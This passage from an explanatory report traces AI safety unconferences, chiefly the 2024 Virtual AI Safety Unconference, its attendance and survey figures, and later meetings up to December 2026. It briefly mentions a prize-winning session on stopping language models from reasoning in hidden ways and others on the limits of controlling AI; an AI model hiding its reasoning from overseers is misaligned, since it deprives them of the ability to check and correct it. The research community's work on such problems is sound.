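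The Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU) followed in 2023, with 41 sessions and about 280 registered participants. Lummis's part in that edition is unclear, because Horizon Events lists only the 2024 edition in its track record. Horizon Events, which is incorporated as a Canadian non-profit under the name Horizon Omega (HΩ), ran the 2024 edition in partnership with AI Safety Camp. In its *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, the main source for that edition, it thanks Linsefors and the camp for starting the series and funding some of the team's stipends. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for the first Montréal meeting, gave a grant for organisers' time and prizes.

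### How VAISU worked in 2024

The 2024 edition took place from 23 to 26 May. Participants proposed and led 40 sessions in several parallel tracks, on topics from interpretability to governance. A custom algorithm built the schedule from people's preferences and availability, though Horizon Omega does not explain how it weighed the two. The organisers probably wanted an algorithm because any of the 780 possible pairs of sessions could clash for somebody, and an online audience is spread across time zones.

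Participants also voted on a $2,000 prize for the ten best sessions, judging them on "impact on research, insight, distillation, and engagement". A quarter of all sessions won, receiving $200 each if the money was split equally. The winners included Steve Omohundro's session on provably safe AI, Filip Sondej's on preventing language models from reasoning in hidden ways, and one on building local communities. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, won for a session on the fundamental limits of controlling AI.

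The organisers were less happy with their matchmaking system, which was meant to recommend people to each other. They called it "weak" because they had not asked for enough information on the registration form or given the work enough time. Someone who knows nobody depends much more on such a system online than at an in-person meeting, where they can talk to whoever is next to them at lunch.

Far fewer people took part than registered:

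| Stage | People | Share of those registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 400 | 100% |
| Joined the event's chat server | about 140–150 | 35–38% |
| Took part in sessions | about 60–100 | 15–25% |
| Answered the survey afterwards | 19 | 5% |

VAISU had four times as many registrations as the New Orleans meeting had places, but no more active participants than that meeting could have held. Survey respondents attended 4.5 sessions on average. If every active participant had done the same, the average session would have had between 7 and 11 people. The true figure was probably lower, since survey respondents tend to be more engaged.

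### Eighteen people

In its request to funders for 2025, Horizon Events wrote that 95% of those surveyed "reported net positive value". The retrospective, to which the request refers, gives the breakdown in percentages. With 19 respondents, these convert to whole people:

- 12 called the event somewhat of a net positive compared with what they would otherwise have done
- 4 called it significantly more valuable
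- 2 called it a game changer, for their career or otherwise
- 1 called it a waste of time

The 95% is therefore 18 people, two-thirds of whom chose the mildest favourable answer. Between 41 and 81 active participants did not answer, nor did the roughly 300 people who registered but never joined a session. The published breakdown lists no neutral answer, and it is unclear whether the form offered one.

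The survey still has some value. Nineteen replies from an audience of 60 to 100 is a fair response for a free online event, and the organisers published the unfavourable answer along with the rest. But the survey shows only that most of the people who chose to reply were glad they came.

Horizon Omega estimated that the meeting led to 30 to 100 new connections, based on the same 19 respondents, who reported an average of 1.8 people they meant to stay in touch with. The respondents alone would account for about 34 connections. If all 60 to 100 active participants had averaged the same number, and each connection was between two of them, the total would be 54 to 90. The low end of the estimate would therefore be right if almost nobody outside the survey made a connection, and the high end if everybody made about as many as the respondents. Horizon Omega did not report how many of these contacts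 led to joint work.

### Online or in the next building

An online unconference is easier to try than an in-person one for a machine learning researcher who is curious about safety but knows nobody in the field. It involves no travel costs, and the researcher can leave after one session without wasting a day. Horizon Omega also published 23 recordings, which are useful to people who never registered. *Past events*, a page that collects feedback on online safety events, quotes a Web-TAISU participant who gained "a better sense of the gaps in my knowledge about AI Safety". That is a good result for a beginner, although the comment may have been hand-picked.

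A virtual event is also easy to skip, which may be why VAISU had 400 registrations but only 60 to 100 active participants. Horizon Omega concluded that it should invite more senior researchers next time. Newcomers may therefore have been less likely to meet established researchers at VAISU than at a meeting held alongside NeurIPS, when many of them are in town anyway.

The researcher also has to hear about the event. Someone who doesn't read AI safety forums has little chance of finding an online unconference, but a meeting near the convention centre can reach people through colleagues and the conference's own channels. Visitors to a very large conference also have reason to look for smaller gatherings. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, Boris the Brave, a first-time attendee who had just joined the AI safety company Timaeus, describes finding perhaps half a dozen posters specifically on safety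 at a conference with 29,000 attendees. Boris concluded that the subject was "better found at workshops and side events", though many of the socials were fully booked.

Boris was already looking for safety research, so the account isn't evidence of what would draw in someone who wasn't. Horizon Omega's results don't include the number of VAISU participants who came from mainstream machine learning. On the available evidence, a side meeting seems more likely than an online event to reach mainstream researchers, as long as its organisers advertise it at the conference. An online event seems better for people who are already interested but can't travel.

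### Horizon Omega in 2025 and 2026

Lummis's organisation paid for most of its own work in 2024 and had no money for 2025 when it wrote its funding request. It still planned a three-day online successor to VAISU, with more than 500 registered participants and an app for voting on the schedule. Lummis promised to run the event on as little as $3,000, working a day and a half a week and covering the rest personally.

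That edition does not seem to have taken place. Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review* mentions no unconference that year. Volunteers ran the organisation in 2025, putting on a seminar series, 18 talks and workshops in Montréal and a hackathon, and helping with a three-day workshop in Louisville on the limits of controlling AI. In the review, the organisation committed to holding a hybrid unconference in 2026, with online sessions and support for local sites, but at the time only the seminars had funding for 2026.

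By early December 2026 there was no sign that the hybrid unconference had happened. The organisation had worked on a permanent meeting place instead. *Ω Labs is open in Montréal* (Orpheus, 2026) announced a space that opened on 1 May, with room for 8 to 10 people to work and 20 to attend an event. Members' fees and donations support it.

The group also held a very small event alongside another technical conference. AI Safety Montréal invited attendees of RustConf, a conference on the Rust programming language, to spend the evening of 10 September with the local safety community at its *RustConf AI Safety Social*. The event had no official connection with the conference, and an online listing showed six attendees.

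### Who gathers safety researchers now

FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, now runs the most regular meetings of safety researchers around large machine learning conferences, called the Alignment Workshops. FAR.AI's *Past Events* dates the first to February 2023 in San Francisco, where it had 80 participants and was not attached to a conference. Later workshops took place just before NeurIPS in 2023 and 2025, and around ICML in 2024 and ICLR in 2025. The 2023 NeurIPS workshop, in New Orleans, drew 149 people, according to Tan (2024) in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*. FAR.AI Staff (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, counted more than 300 researchers over two days in December 2025, about twice as many.

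Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, had praised the small discussion groups at the 2018 unconference. No source says that the unconference influenced the workshops, which work differently. A programme committee helps organise them and invited speakers give the main talks, although the San Diego programme also had breakout discussions and time for one-on-one conversations. Established researchers from outside the field may well prefer this format because the speakers are known in advance, but it offers less to students who want to propose a session.

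FAR.AI's 2024 programme in Vienna also included an unconference. Tan (2024), in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, reports that 129 people attended the main workshop on the Sunday before ICML and about 250 attended an open social afterwards. Nearly 100 then came to an informal "Monday Unconference" with 18 lightning talks and five sessions. This is the closest known successor in form to the New Orleans meeting. It was about the same size, took place beside a major machine learning conference and had twice as many lightning talks as the 2022 timetable could hold. But even if all five sessions ran at once, the groups would have averaged about 20 people, leaving less time for each person to speak.

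Elsewhere, AI safety unconferences are mostly for people who already know the subject. The Melbourne unconference of 28 November 2025 had about 50 places, and its unpaid organisers chose participants by application. AISUM25's *Frequently Asked Questions* says there would be little introductory material and gives an expected ticket price of about 50 Australian dollars, with cheaper options for those who needed them. AI Safety Tracker, an events listing, includes a free five-day unconference in Berkeley in August 2026 for more than 100 researchers working on mathematical approaches to alignment.

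AI Safety Camp's organisers run a more open version online. *MAISU 2026* advertised four days in April 2026 with no fee and no expertise required. Hosts picked their own times and video platforms, with no scheduling algorithm. This takes much less work to organise than VAISU did, but more sessions clash.

Nothing similar appears to accompany NeurIPS 2026, which is split between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. An unconference in one city would miss everyone in the other two. FAR.AI's *Events* lists no meeting beside the conference, and the next Alignment Workshop is in San Francisco in April 2027. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 official workshops for 11 to 13 December, including one on the safety and security of AI agents in Sydney and one on the security of language models in Paris. Lummis's organisation, Horizon Omega, is hosting the Montréal hub of AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*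 that week, from 7 to 12 December.
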